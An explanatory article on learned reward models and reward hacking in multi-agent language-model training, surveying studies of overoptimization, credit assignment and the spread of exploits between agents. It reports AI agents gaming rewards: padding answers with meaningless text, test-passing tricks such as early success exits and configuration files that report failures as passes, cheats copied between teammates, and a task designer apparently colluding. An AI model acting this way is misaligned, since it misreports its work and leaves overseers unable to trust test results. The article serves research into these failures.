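# Reward-model ensembles and the limits of learned rewards in multi-agent training

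## Training several agents on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such systems, called agents, learn in the same environment, so each agent's results depend on what the others do. Its uses include games, robot swarms and self-driving vehicles, and more recently teams of language models that split a task, exchange messages and combine their work.

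Sometimes a program can compute the reward, for instance as the share of tests that a piece of software passes. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good summary or a convincing argument, so developers train a reward model, which learns to score behaviour, usually from human or AI preferences or from labelled correct answers. Its scores only approximate the intended objective, which is what the designers want the team to achieve. The score that training maximises is called the proxy reward, and agents can raise it without doing anything useful. A common safeguard is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and optimise cautiously where their scores differ. Most of the evidence on this safeguard comes from training one agent, so its use with several agents needs separate study.

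### A team as a Markov game

Theorists describe a team of this kind as a Markov game. At each step, every agent observes the state of the environment, and all the agents pick their actions simultaneously. The combination of actions determines the odds of each possible next state and the reward each agent receives.

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this setting in roughly the following notation. There are m agents and H steps. In state s the agents choose a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₘ), the next state follows the probability distribution P(· | s, a), and agent i receives the reward rᵢ(s, a). Agent i's policy πᵢ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state, and the list π = (π₁, …, πₘ) is the joint policy. One complete play produces a trajectory τ, the record of all states and joint actions. The value Vᵢ(π) is agent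 i's expected total reward over the H steps when all agents follow π.

If all agents receive the same reward, the team tries to maximize a single value V(π). With separate rewards, a change that helps one agent can hurt another, and the usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone.

For language models, an action is typically a whole message or answer, and each agent may see only part of the situation. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent large example, in which one copy of a language model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. The developers add up the reward over the whole organisation and apply the same training signal to every token that any member wrote. The rewards come from 147 training environments, and another language model grades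 tasks that have a rubric. After training, the eight-specialist organisation scored 39.0% on a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone. Not all systems use a single shared reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) counted ten works with a shared reward, fifteen with a hybrid of several kinds and six with rewards from a verifier, in a curated collection of 84.

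### Fitting a reward model to preferences

People find it hard to give a trajectory a mark out of ten and much easier to say which of two they like better. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into scores. Let R(τ) be the total score that the reward model gives to trajectory τ, summed over its steps. The formula sets the probability that a judge prefers τ to τ′ at

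P(τ preferred to τ′) = e^R(τ) / (e^R(τ) + e^R(τ′)) = σ(R(τ) − R(τ′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose two agents plan a trip over two turns. One books trains and hotels, and the other picks restaurants and museums. The reward model gives one plan 1.2 and 0.9 for its two turns, a total of 2.1, and gives another plan 0.8 and 0.5, a total of 1.3. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a judge will choose the first plan about 69% of the time.

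Fitting adjusts the model so that it gives high probability to the choices judges made. For each comparison, the training loss is −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)). The loss is 0.37 if the judge chose the first plan and 1.17 if the judge chose the second. The correction to the score difference is more than twice as large in the second case (0.69 against 0.31 per unit of step size).

The formula uses only the difference between total rewards, so adding ten points to every trajectory changes nothing, and neither does moving points from one turn of a plan to another. Zhang and colleagues had this problem in their multi-agent experiments. The rewards they learned by plain fitting were sparse and spiky along the trajectory, which made them hard to train on, so they added a penalty on jumps between neighbouring steps. It is also unclear how to divide the reward between agents, because a judge who prefers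 the first travel plan has not said whether the trains or the restaurants decided it. Zhang and colleagues assume a separate preference label for each agent. A single label for the whole team is cheaper to collect but carries less information.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, trained teams of two small language models on a learned reward. Their reward model takes the joint history of both agents as input and learns from comparisons between whole trajectories. They used a written reward function instead of human judges to pick the better trajectory in each comparison, so they could also train the same teams directly on that function and measure how much performance they lost by using the learned reward.

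### Training the policies

The two dominant algorithms are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO lets the current policies act and estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the result was than expected. It then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. The expectation comes from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the score. To keep one batch of experience from moving a policy too far, PPO gives no further credit for changing an action's probability once the ratio of new to old probability leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, for some small ε. GRPO uses no critic. It draws a group of outputs for the same task and, in the version given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), computes each advantage as the output's score minus the group's mean, divided by the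 group's standard deviation. For example, four team trajectories with scores of 2.1, 1.7, 1.3 and 0.9 would get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

With a learned reward, the choice between the group method and the critic method can matter a great deal. The group method is a multi-agent form of GRPO, and the critic method uses one critic for the whole team. The table shows results from Liu and colleagues for teams whose members act without communicating. All figures are percentages on the task's own measure.

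| Task | Group method, written reward | Group method, learned reward | Critic method, written reward | Critic method, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (quality score) | 93.5 | 86.3 | 95.2 | 23.9 |
| Coding (tests passed) | 71.3 | 61.0 | 75.2 | 46.5 |
| Function calls (correct) | 43.8 | 22.7 | 53.4 | 7.2 |
| Travel plans (valid) | 76.2 | 70.5 | 84.3 | 37.5 |

The critic method does better than the group method on the written reward but much worse on the learned one. Liu and colleagues think that a critic fitted to an imperfect, changing reward adds its own errors. That seems plausible, but it can hardly hold in general, since the MAPoRL system described below trains critics on a learned score with good results. MAPoRL's verifier learned from roughly 300,000 labelled solutions, while one of Liu and colleagues' settings used 80 comparisons in total. Even the group method lost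 about half its accuracy on function calls. Liu and colleagues' summary that learned rewards approach the performance of well-defined ones fits the other three tasks better than function calls.

Whichever algorithm they use, developers usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is a charge for moving a policy's output distribution away from that of a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this round of training. Training then maximises the average of

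R(τ) − η · log(π(τ) / πref(τ)),

where π(τ) and πref(τ) are the probabilities that the current and the reference policies give to the agents' choices in τ, and η sets the price. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. An output that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference costs log 10, about 2.3, times η. In a team whose members choose independently the probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add up, and five agents that have each drifted this far pay five times as much. The main reason for the penalty is that a reward model learns from a limited range of outputs and its scores deserve less trust outside it. The penalty has another use, too. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a team that learns from checkable rewards, with no learned reward model to distrust, and keeps a reference penalty to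 help preserve the model's general abilities.

Developers can also optimise against a reward model without training any policy. In best-of-K selection, they draw K outputs and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. For a team of agents, each output would be a complete joint attempt. If scores never tie, the best of 16 draws falls on average at the 94th percentile of the policy's outputs, as ranked by the reward model. Zarov and colleagues used a closely related method, in which eight independent attempts followed by a selector matched the average scores of the trained organisation but took nearly twice as long.

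### When a proxy can mislead

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the intended objective falls or fails to improve. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the possibility of a fall an exact form. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under the intended objective and J̃(π) for its expected total under the proxy. The two reward functions form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ with

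J̃(π) > J̃(π′) and J(π) < J(π′).

The proxy and the intended objective rank these two policies in opposite orders. Training uses only the proxy, so a move from π′ to π counts as an improvement.

Their example has one robot and a written reward. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each is worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. The proxy and the true reward rank these plans in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, and the shortened reward is safe in this sense. It is no longer safe if the robot may randomise. Cleaning just the attic on nine days out of ten then scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 0.9, while cleaning just the kitchen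 every day scores 0 and is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any finite environment and over all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended objective does, or if one of the two is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, and two non-constant linear functions that never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders must rank all policies identically. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when only a finite set of policies is considered. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to that second result, namely that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

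The theorem covers a single decision-maker. The definition extends to teams if π stands for a joint policy, but agents that randomise independently can reach only some joint policies, so the proof does not carry over unchanged. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking, since training may never come near the policies that the proxy misranks. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, offers a less demanding test for proxies that correlate with the intended objective under a reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the test, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that is best for the proxy does worse on the intended objective than the reference policy. This is closer to what a developer fears, but it misses some bad outcomes.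 True quality often rises and then falls during training, and the test will not flag a team that passes through a far better policy and ends slightly above its starting point.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes how one language model exploited a combination of two ordinary-looking written rewards. The model earned a point for a correct answer and a point for using fewer than 200 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). It had to find the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. When trained on correctness alone, it worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, but when trained on the sum of the two rewards, it gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens. Guessing can earn more than careful work under the combined reward. If careful work always takes at least 200 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time, it earns 0.8 on average, while a short blind guess that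 is right 5% of the time earns 1.05, because it always gets the point for length.

### MAPoRL: a discussion with a learned score

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained a team of language models on a learned reward from start to finish. Several models first answer the same question independently. In each later turn, every model reads all the earlier answers and writes a new one, and a majority vote decides the final answer. The questions come from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another.

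The reward model here is a verifier, a language model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Its training data for GSM8K contained 7,463 questions, each with 20 correct and 20 incorrect solutions. It classified 91% of solutions correctly on GSM8K and 92% on ANLI. The agents' prompts also include its scores, so the verifier informs their discussion as well as setting their reward.

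An agent's reward for an answer combines the verifier's current score with its later ones:

reward = (v₁ + γ·v₂ + γ²·v₃ + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …).

Here v₁ is the score of the answer, v₂ is the average score of all agents' answers one turn later, and so on, while γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count. In one of the paper's sample discussions, an agent's first answer was wrong and scored 0.168. A turn later, all three agents had the right answer, with scores of 0.845, 0.838 and 0.836. With γ = 1 and only these two turns, the wrong answer would receive (0.168 + 0.840) / 2, or about 0.50. The formula therefore gives an answer the same credit for the group's later improvement whether or not the answer contributed to it. The paper also defines a version that counts only the agent's own later scores, and its training settings refer to that version, with γ = 1.

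Park and colleagues trained the agents with a multi-agent form of PPO and a light KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient was 0.0002 per token, so a 300-token answer with one unit of divergence at every token would have only 0.06 subtracted from its reward.

Training improved the accuracy of discussions between models of around three billion parameters. Three untrained models discussing GSM8K problems became less accurate by the third turn, going from 67.7% correct to 68.8% and then 64.0%. Models trained on ANLI, a different task, also started at 67.7% but rose to 71.2% and then 72.0%. Accuracy was measured against labelled answers, so the gain is in the intended objective and not only in the verifier's score. The gain also seems to come from the discussion itself, because when Park and colleagues gave the models GSM8K questions with no discussion to read, the trained models scored 60.4% and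 61.1%, against 60.9% for the untrained model.

Park and colleagues had to repair the reward along the way. Early on, the agents learned to give very short answers with hardly any reasoning, so the researchers added a penalty for answers under 50 tokens. On ANLI, the agents then met the length requirement with meaningless text.

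## How a team learns to exploit a reward model

When MAPoRL agents met a length requirement with meaningless text, their verifier scored that text too highly, so training made it more common. Most of what researchers know about this process comes from experiments with a single language model.

### True quality rises, then falls

Measuring how far a policy can raise its score from a reward model before quality suffers requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, and human judgments at that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called its score the gold reward and treated it as the intended objective. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller proxy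 reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised one policy against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-K selection, and tracked the gold reward during optimisation.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, flattened and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two short formulas fit the curves:

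- best-of-K selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-K selection and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-K selection peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. The divergence for K draws is log K − (K − 1)/K, so this peak comes at about 150 draws. With more draws, the winner's proxy score keeps rising while its gold reward falls, and by d = 4, or about 24 million draws, the gain has fallen back to zero.

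Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula using data up to K = 1,000, and it still fit the results when they extended the experiment to K = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could be optimised further before the gold reward began to fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. The KL penalty worked like early stopping in these runs. It made the gold reward settle sooner but did not raise it at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

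### What later work has changed

Developers can also train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in policies trained this way, so leaving out the reward model does not remove the problem. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fit these results well, but a quadratic in d fit them about as well.

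Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and D the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, D). In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. They prove that no method can gain more than

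σ · √(2 · min(D, log(1 + 2pM))).

Part of the limit depends on data, because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so even with perfect use of the data, the gains grow slowly as M increases.

The experiment by Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. They tested this by selecting and reweighting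 outputs of one fixed policy and left policy training to future work.

Many developers now use a language model as the judge. With these judges, the true reward sometimes levels off instead of falling. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two of them on medical and science questions. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel of judges 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one agreed 92% of the time. Training against the weaker judge sharply raised the scores it gave, but the panel's scores rose much less and then plateaued. Using the stronger judge reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it.

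Whether quality falls can depend on how common bad outputs are at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which concerns training on automatic checks of answers, writes the share of correct outputs as p(1 − q), where p is the share of outputs the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 50% to 75%, correct outputs fall from 25% to 20%. In the paper's experiment, correctness fell throughout the recorded training when q started at 50% and rose throughout when q started at 10%. The paper also describes three cases in which the training record is identical but correctness follows different paths, so a developer who watches only the verifier's decisions could not tell a healthy run from a failing one.

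### Why reward models err

Preferences do not show how to divide a team's reward, and they also do not show which features of good work caused it to be preferred. Suppose strong teams usually open by listing who will do what, and in 900 of 1,000 comparisons the team with the tidier list also did the better work. A reward model that uses only the list would predict 90% of the labels correctly. Once agents train on its score, every team, good or bad, writes a tidy list, and the list no longer provides any information about the work.

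*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) shows this in a diagram with two routes to the predicted reward, one from features that matter for the true reward and one from features that merely accompany them, such as length or style. Ordinary fitting doesn't block either route because both help predict the labels.

Random error alone would do less damage. Gao and colleagues show what happens when the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves. An output that scores x points above average on the proxy is then better than average by

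x · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has half the variance of the true reward, the factor is two thirds, and an output that scores 3 points higher on the proxy has a true reward 2 points higher on average. The true reward would rise less than the proxy, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore suspect that the fall in their curves comes mainly from outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the model keeps adding points for length well past the point where it helps.

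A reward model also has to reduce many qualities to one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score, and that training will then favour whichever is easier to produce. They develop this into a general hypothesis about reward hacking, which is useful for organising the known cases but makes few predictions precise enough to be proved wrong.

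Polished talk is a particular risk with teams of language models, whose main product is often a discussion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent in a self-improvement loop whose score from a language-model judge rose after a change of wording, although its precision at finding defects did not change. Human judges make comparable mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts from researchers, retells a single-agent case in which a simulated robot hand was trained with a reward learned from human comparisons of video clips. The hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its claw between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping.

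Zhang and colleagues provide some direct evidence of reward-model error with several agents. They found that a reward model trained without their smoothing penalty could rely on patterns in the agents' observations that were unrelated to the reward. They did not report agents exploiting this error.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) bounds the harm such errors can do. With N comparisons, the error in each agent's learned reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times the data. Suppose that the learned and true total rewards differ by at most δ for every joint policy, and that the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium under the learned reward. An agent that changes only its own policy cannot gain under the learned reward, so it can gain at most 2δ under the true reward, because the learned reward can be off by δ on the old policy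 and by δ on the new one. It is difficult to keep the error within δ for every joint policy, because the theorem assumes preference data that cover everything relevant to each agent's role, and optimisation tends to lead agents into situations where the data are sparse.

### Which errors a policy finds

Many flaws in a reward model never matter because the policy never produces the outputs that would trigger them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which flaws a policy learns to exploit repeatedly. They trained one small language model with GRPO on math problems, using a language-model judge to compare each answer with a reference. Judges of this kind sometimes accept nonsense, such as an answer containing only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

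The researchers defined each such pattern's exposure as the share of responses containing it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts half the time collects about 2.6 rewards per step. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take over had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

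Picking a reward model by its accuracy can mean picking one that the policy exploits more often. One judge scored 97.9% on a fixed test, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from scored 93.3%, and the policy exploited it in one run of three. The more accurate judge happened to accept the lone brace 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the other.

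Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because of how GRPO calculates advantages. The algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts one answer, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. An exploit on a hard problem may be the only answer that receives any reward, so training pushes towards it more strongly than on an easy problem, where several other answers also succeed.

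Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by mixing them into the data of an earlier training stage, because the untouched policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Their result is therefore good evidence about which flaw a policy ends up exploiting once it produces several of these patterns, but much weaker evidence about how often a policy finds a flaw by itself.

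A team is probably more likely than a single agent to stumble on an exploit. If each of eight agents has a 1% chance of producing an exploit during a task, the chance that at least one does is 7.7%. When the agents are copies of one model, as in Avalon-M1, one agent's successful exploit changes the weights of all of them. When the agents have separate weights, the effect depends on how the team's score determines each agent's reward.

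### Exploits in multi-agent training

The best-documented recent case comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and take territory. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the training of a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to play the game. The developers wrote the reward by hand, giving an agent 1 point for each supply centre it gained and, to encourage negotiation, 0.02 points for each message it sent during the movement phases. Fifty messages therefore earned as much as one supply centre, regardless of their content.

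Late in training, the agent began to send the same message several times and to write duplicate entries in its private diary, though the diary entries earned no reward. Yan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking that spread to a similar but unrewarded action, but they did not test the cause. One plausible explanation is that their version of GRPO gives a whole game a single advantage, so reinforcing duplicate messages also reinforces anything that tends to occur in the same games. It is also unclear how much harm the habit did. It appeared in the more successful of two runs, in which the total reward kept improving, and the paper does not report whether the duplicates made the agent lose territory.

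A team of agents in the computer game StarCraft II found a more damaging exploit, again with a written reward. According to Dharna and colleagues, the developers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies have shields that grow back, and the agents repeatedly shot these shields down and let them recover instead of killing the enemies.

Agents can also exploit a reward that depends on other agents' performance. In the training method PAIRED, one agent designs tasks for two others and earns the difference between their scores, which is meant to favour tasks that are hard but possible. When researchers applied the method to robot control, the task designer apparently learned to tell the two agents apart. It pushed harder on the robot that was supposed to do badly and made things easy for the other. Dharna and colleagues call this collusion. The original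 researchers never fully worked out how the designer told the agents apart.

Clear cases with both several agents and a learned reward are harder to find. MAPoRL's short answers and filler text are the best example. The teams that Liu and colleagues trained did worse with learned rewards than with written ones, but noisy rewards can cause that without any exploit. Few projects have trained teams on learned rewards so far, so the shortage of cases is weak evidence of safety. Teams readily exploit written rewards, and single-agent work shows that learned rewards can be exploited too.

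### How one agent's exploit reaches the others

Agents in a team read each other's work, so when one discovers an exploit, all the others can use it, including agents that would never have found it alone.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (October 2026) tested this with programming tasks in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. The flawed reward came from a leaky test program, not a learned reward model. The program ran the agents' code and loaded the files they wrote, so an agent could pass by ending the test early with a success signal or by adding a configuration file that reported failures as passes. The researchers trained small models on documents about the test environment, then gave them 500 steps of reinforcement learning on the leaky test. Two of these models became the sources of the exploit, one mostly using the configuration file and the other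 mostly using the early exit.

Other models, which were not retrained, then saw some of the sources' passing code from other tasks before writing their own. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the leaky test and failed a strict one. The table shows the percentage of hacks after a model had seen ten examples. The last column covers episodes in which the models failed at first and could revise their code using the test's error messages. It shows the percentage of these episodes with at least one hack.

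| Model | Configuration file | Early exit | Configuration file, after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The configuration file spread more easily, probably because it resembles ordinary test code that a careful programmer might reuse. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the exploit on its first attempt, but it used the exploit in a quarter of the episodes in which that attempt failed. The exploit also spread through a shared memory of earlier submissions and their test results, most strongly to Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7.

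Hacking also spread from one role to another. The source models had learned to hack as programmers, and when Hu and colleagues used them as planners, their plans included the hacks. Llama 3.3 70B almost never copied a hack from these two models' code, but it produced one on 16% of problems when it followed the configuration-file model's plans, and on 41% when the planner could revise the plan after failures. It produced none when it followed plans from a model that had not learned to hack.

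Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for an exploit to keep spreading after its source has left. Each new agent sees k passing submissions from the agent before it. Let θ be the chance that it hacks when exactly one of the k is a hack, and u its chance of passing when none is. As long as hacks are rare, each step multiplies their share of passing work by about

kθ / u.

With five examples and θ = 0.1, the factor is 1.25 on tasks where u is 0.4, so hacks spread. On easier tasks, where u is 0.8, the factor is 0.63 and hacks die out because honest successes dilute the exploit. On hard tasks, chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents used the early exit more and more, and the code comments justifying it became more persuasive from one agent to the next.

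A coordinator can make reward hacking worse without cheating itself. Hu and colleagues let coordinating models assign tasks based on each agent's record. Several of them chose the hacking agent more often than its honest counterpart because its record of passed tests looked better. The hacking agent then produced more of the code that others read.

### Vaid's experiments

Hu and colleagues' sources learned to cheat through training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) showed that exploits can also arise and spread among standard models with fixed weights. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and required agents to report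 a task they could not complete. Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's last submission and whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the cheat, because the team instructions also included a statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents read that statement, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and no such statement. In a cleaner experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, one accepted cheat still raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

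Models differed greatly. The same change took gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so these results should not be read as a ranking of developers.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the file used one themselves. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission. The labels clearly had an effect, because adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But a rejected cheat gives no permission, and many agents seem to copy it because it shows them how to pass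 a test that every honest solution fails.

In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, cheating spread from one planted cheater. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%. In smaller teams, the effect of a warning depended on its timing. 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat.

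### What carries over to learned rewards

Vaid used a faulty test that rejected all correct work, so agents could pass only by cheating. Reward models usually fail differently. A reasonably accurate one gives good work a high score most of the time, so agents can earn reward honestly, which dilutes any exploit by Hu and colleagues' formula. The results should apply to reward models best on tasks that are too hard for the team, because Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on such tasks, and the hacks in Hu and colleagues' chains persisted mainly on them.

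Agents also need a way to notice that an exploit worked. Vaid's agents could read the test and the labels. A reward model's flaws are harder to see, but some systems show the agents its scores. In MAPoRL, every agent reads the verifier's scores for earlier answers. An agent that sees a high score beside a teammate's empty but well-phrased answer could learn that such answers work, much as it could from an "accepted" label.

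Vaid's results are probably milder than they would be in training, because the models' weights were fixed. The habit of cheating faded quickly once its context was gone. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated on a new problem if the predecessor had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if it had not. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. During training, each rewarded cheat would also change the weights. Suppose that seven of eight agents' attempts at a task cheat and pass, while the eighth is honest and fails. GRPO gives each cheat an advantage of 0.35 and the honest attempt −2.47, so it penalizes an honest attempt most when honest attempts are rare. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter a training set cause lasting harm, and Hu and colleagues did not retrain the models that picked up the exploit.

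Claude Opus 5.5's good behaviour may not carry over either, because it had an explicit rule to follow and a faulty test to report. If a reward model slightly overrates confident phrasing, an agent trained on it breaks no rule by sounding confident, and neither do teammates who pick up the habit.

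## Turning a team score into each agent's reward

A reward model that overrates confident phrasing gives the whole team a wrong score, but a team can also learn the wrong behaviour from a correct score. Suppose a judge correctly marks down a travel plan because it sends the traveller to a closed restaurant. If the agent that booked the trains receives the same low reward as the agent that picked the restaurant, training discourages good train bookings. Or suppose the developers add a bonus for short plans, and the agents earn it by leaving out the opening hours. The judge's score is still correct, but it now has less influence on the total reward. A more accurate reward model would not correct how the score is divided among the agents or what the bonus encourages.

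### When an agent's reward agrees with the team's

G(a) is the team's score when the agents take the joint action a, and gᵢ(a) is agent i's own reward. Wolpert and Tumer's *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls a system factored if gᵢ and G always move in the same direction when only agent i changes its action. No agent can then gain from a change that hurts the team. The best joint action for the team is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because any agent that could raise its own reward by changing its action alone would also raise the team's score, which is already as high as possible. The team can still settle on a worse equilibrium. If two agents score 10 when both follow plan A, 5 when both follow plan B and 0 when they follow different plans, neither gains by leaving plan B on its own.

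*Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* notes that agents' rewards can add up to the team's score without being factored, so an agent can raise its own reward while lowering the team's score. For example, an agent that spends most of the travel budget on a hotel might raise its own reward by 3 and lower the restaurant agent's by 5, reducing the total by 2.

Giving every agent the full team score (gᵢ = G) is factored by definition, but it is a noisy signal. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* uses the term learnability for how strongly a reward responds to an agent's own moves compared with everyone else's. If ten agents make independent contributions of equal variance, each agent's choices explain 10% of the variation in the shared score. With 100 agents, they explain 1%. Zhang describes a similar problem in long runs, where one final score carries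 little information about any single decision. Most academic methods in Zhang's collection train on runs of up to about 100 decisions, while the longest runs that companies report contain thousands.

Noise of this kind leads to free-riding. An agent that does nothing useful receives the same reward as the teammates who did the work. Xia and Herrmann (2026) call this the lazy agent problem in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Work that raises the team's score also raises the agent's own reward, but the agent may never detect the connection. Free-riding gives an agent more reward than useful work only if work also carries a penalty, such as one on the text it writes.

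### Counterfactual credit

A difference reward tells an agent how much the team's score depends on it:

Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(a without agent i's contribution).

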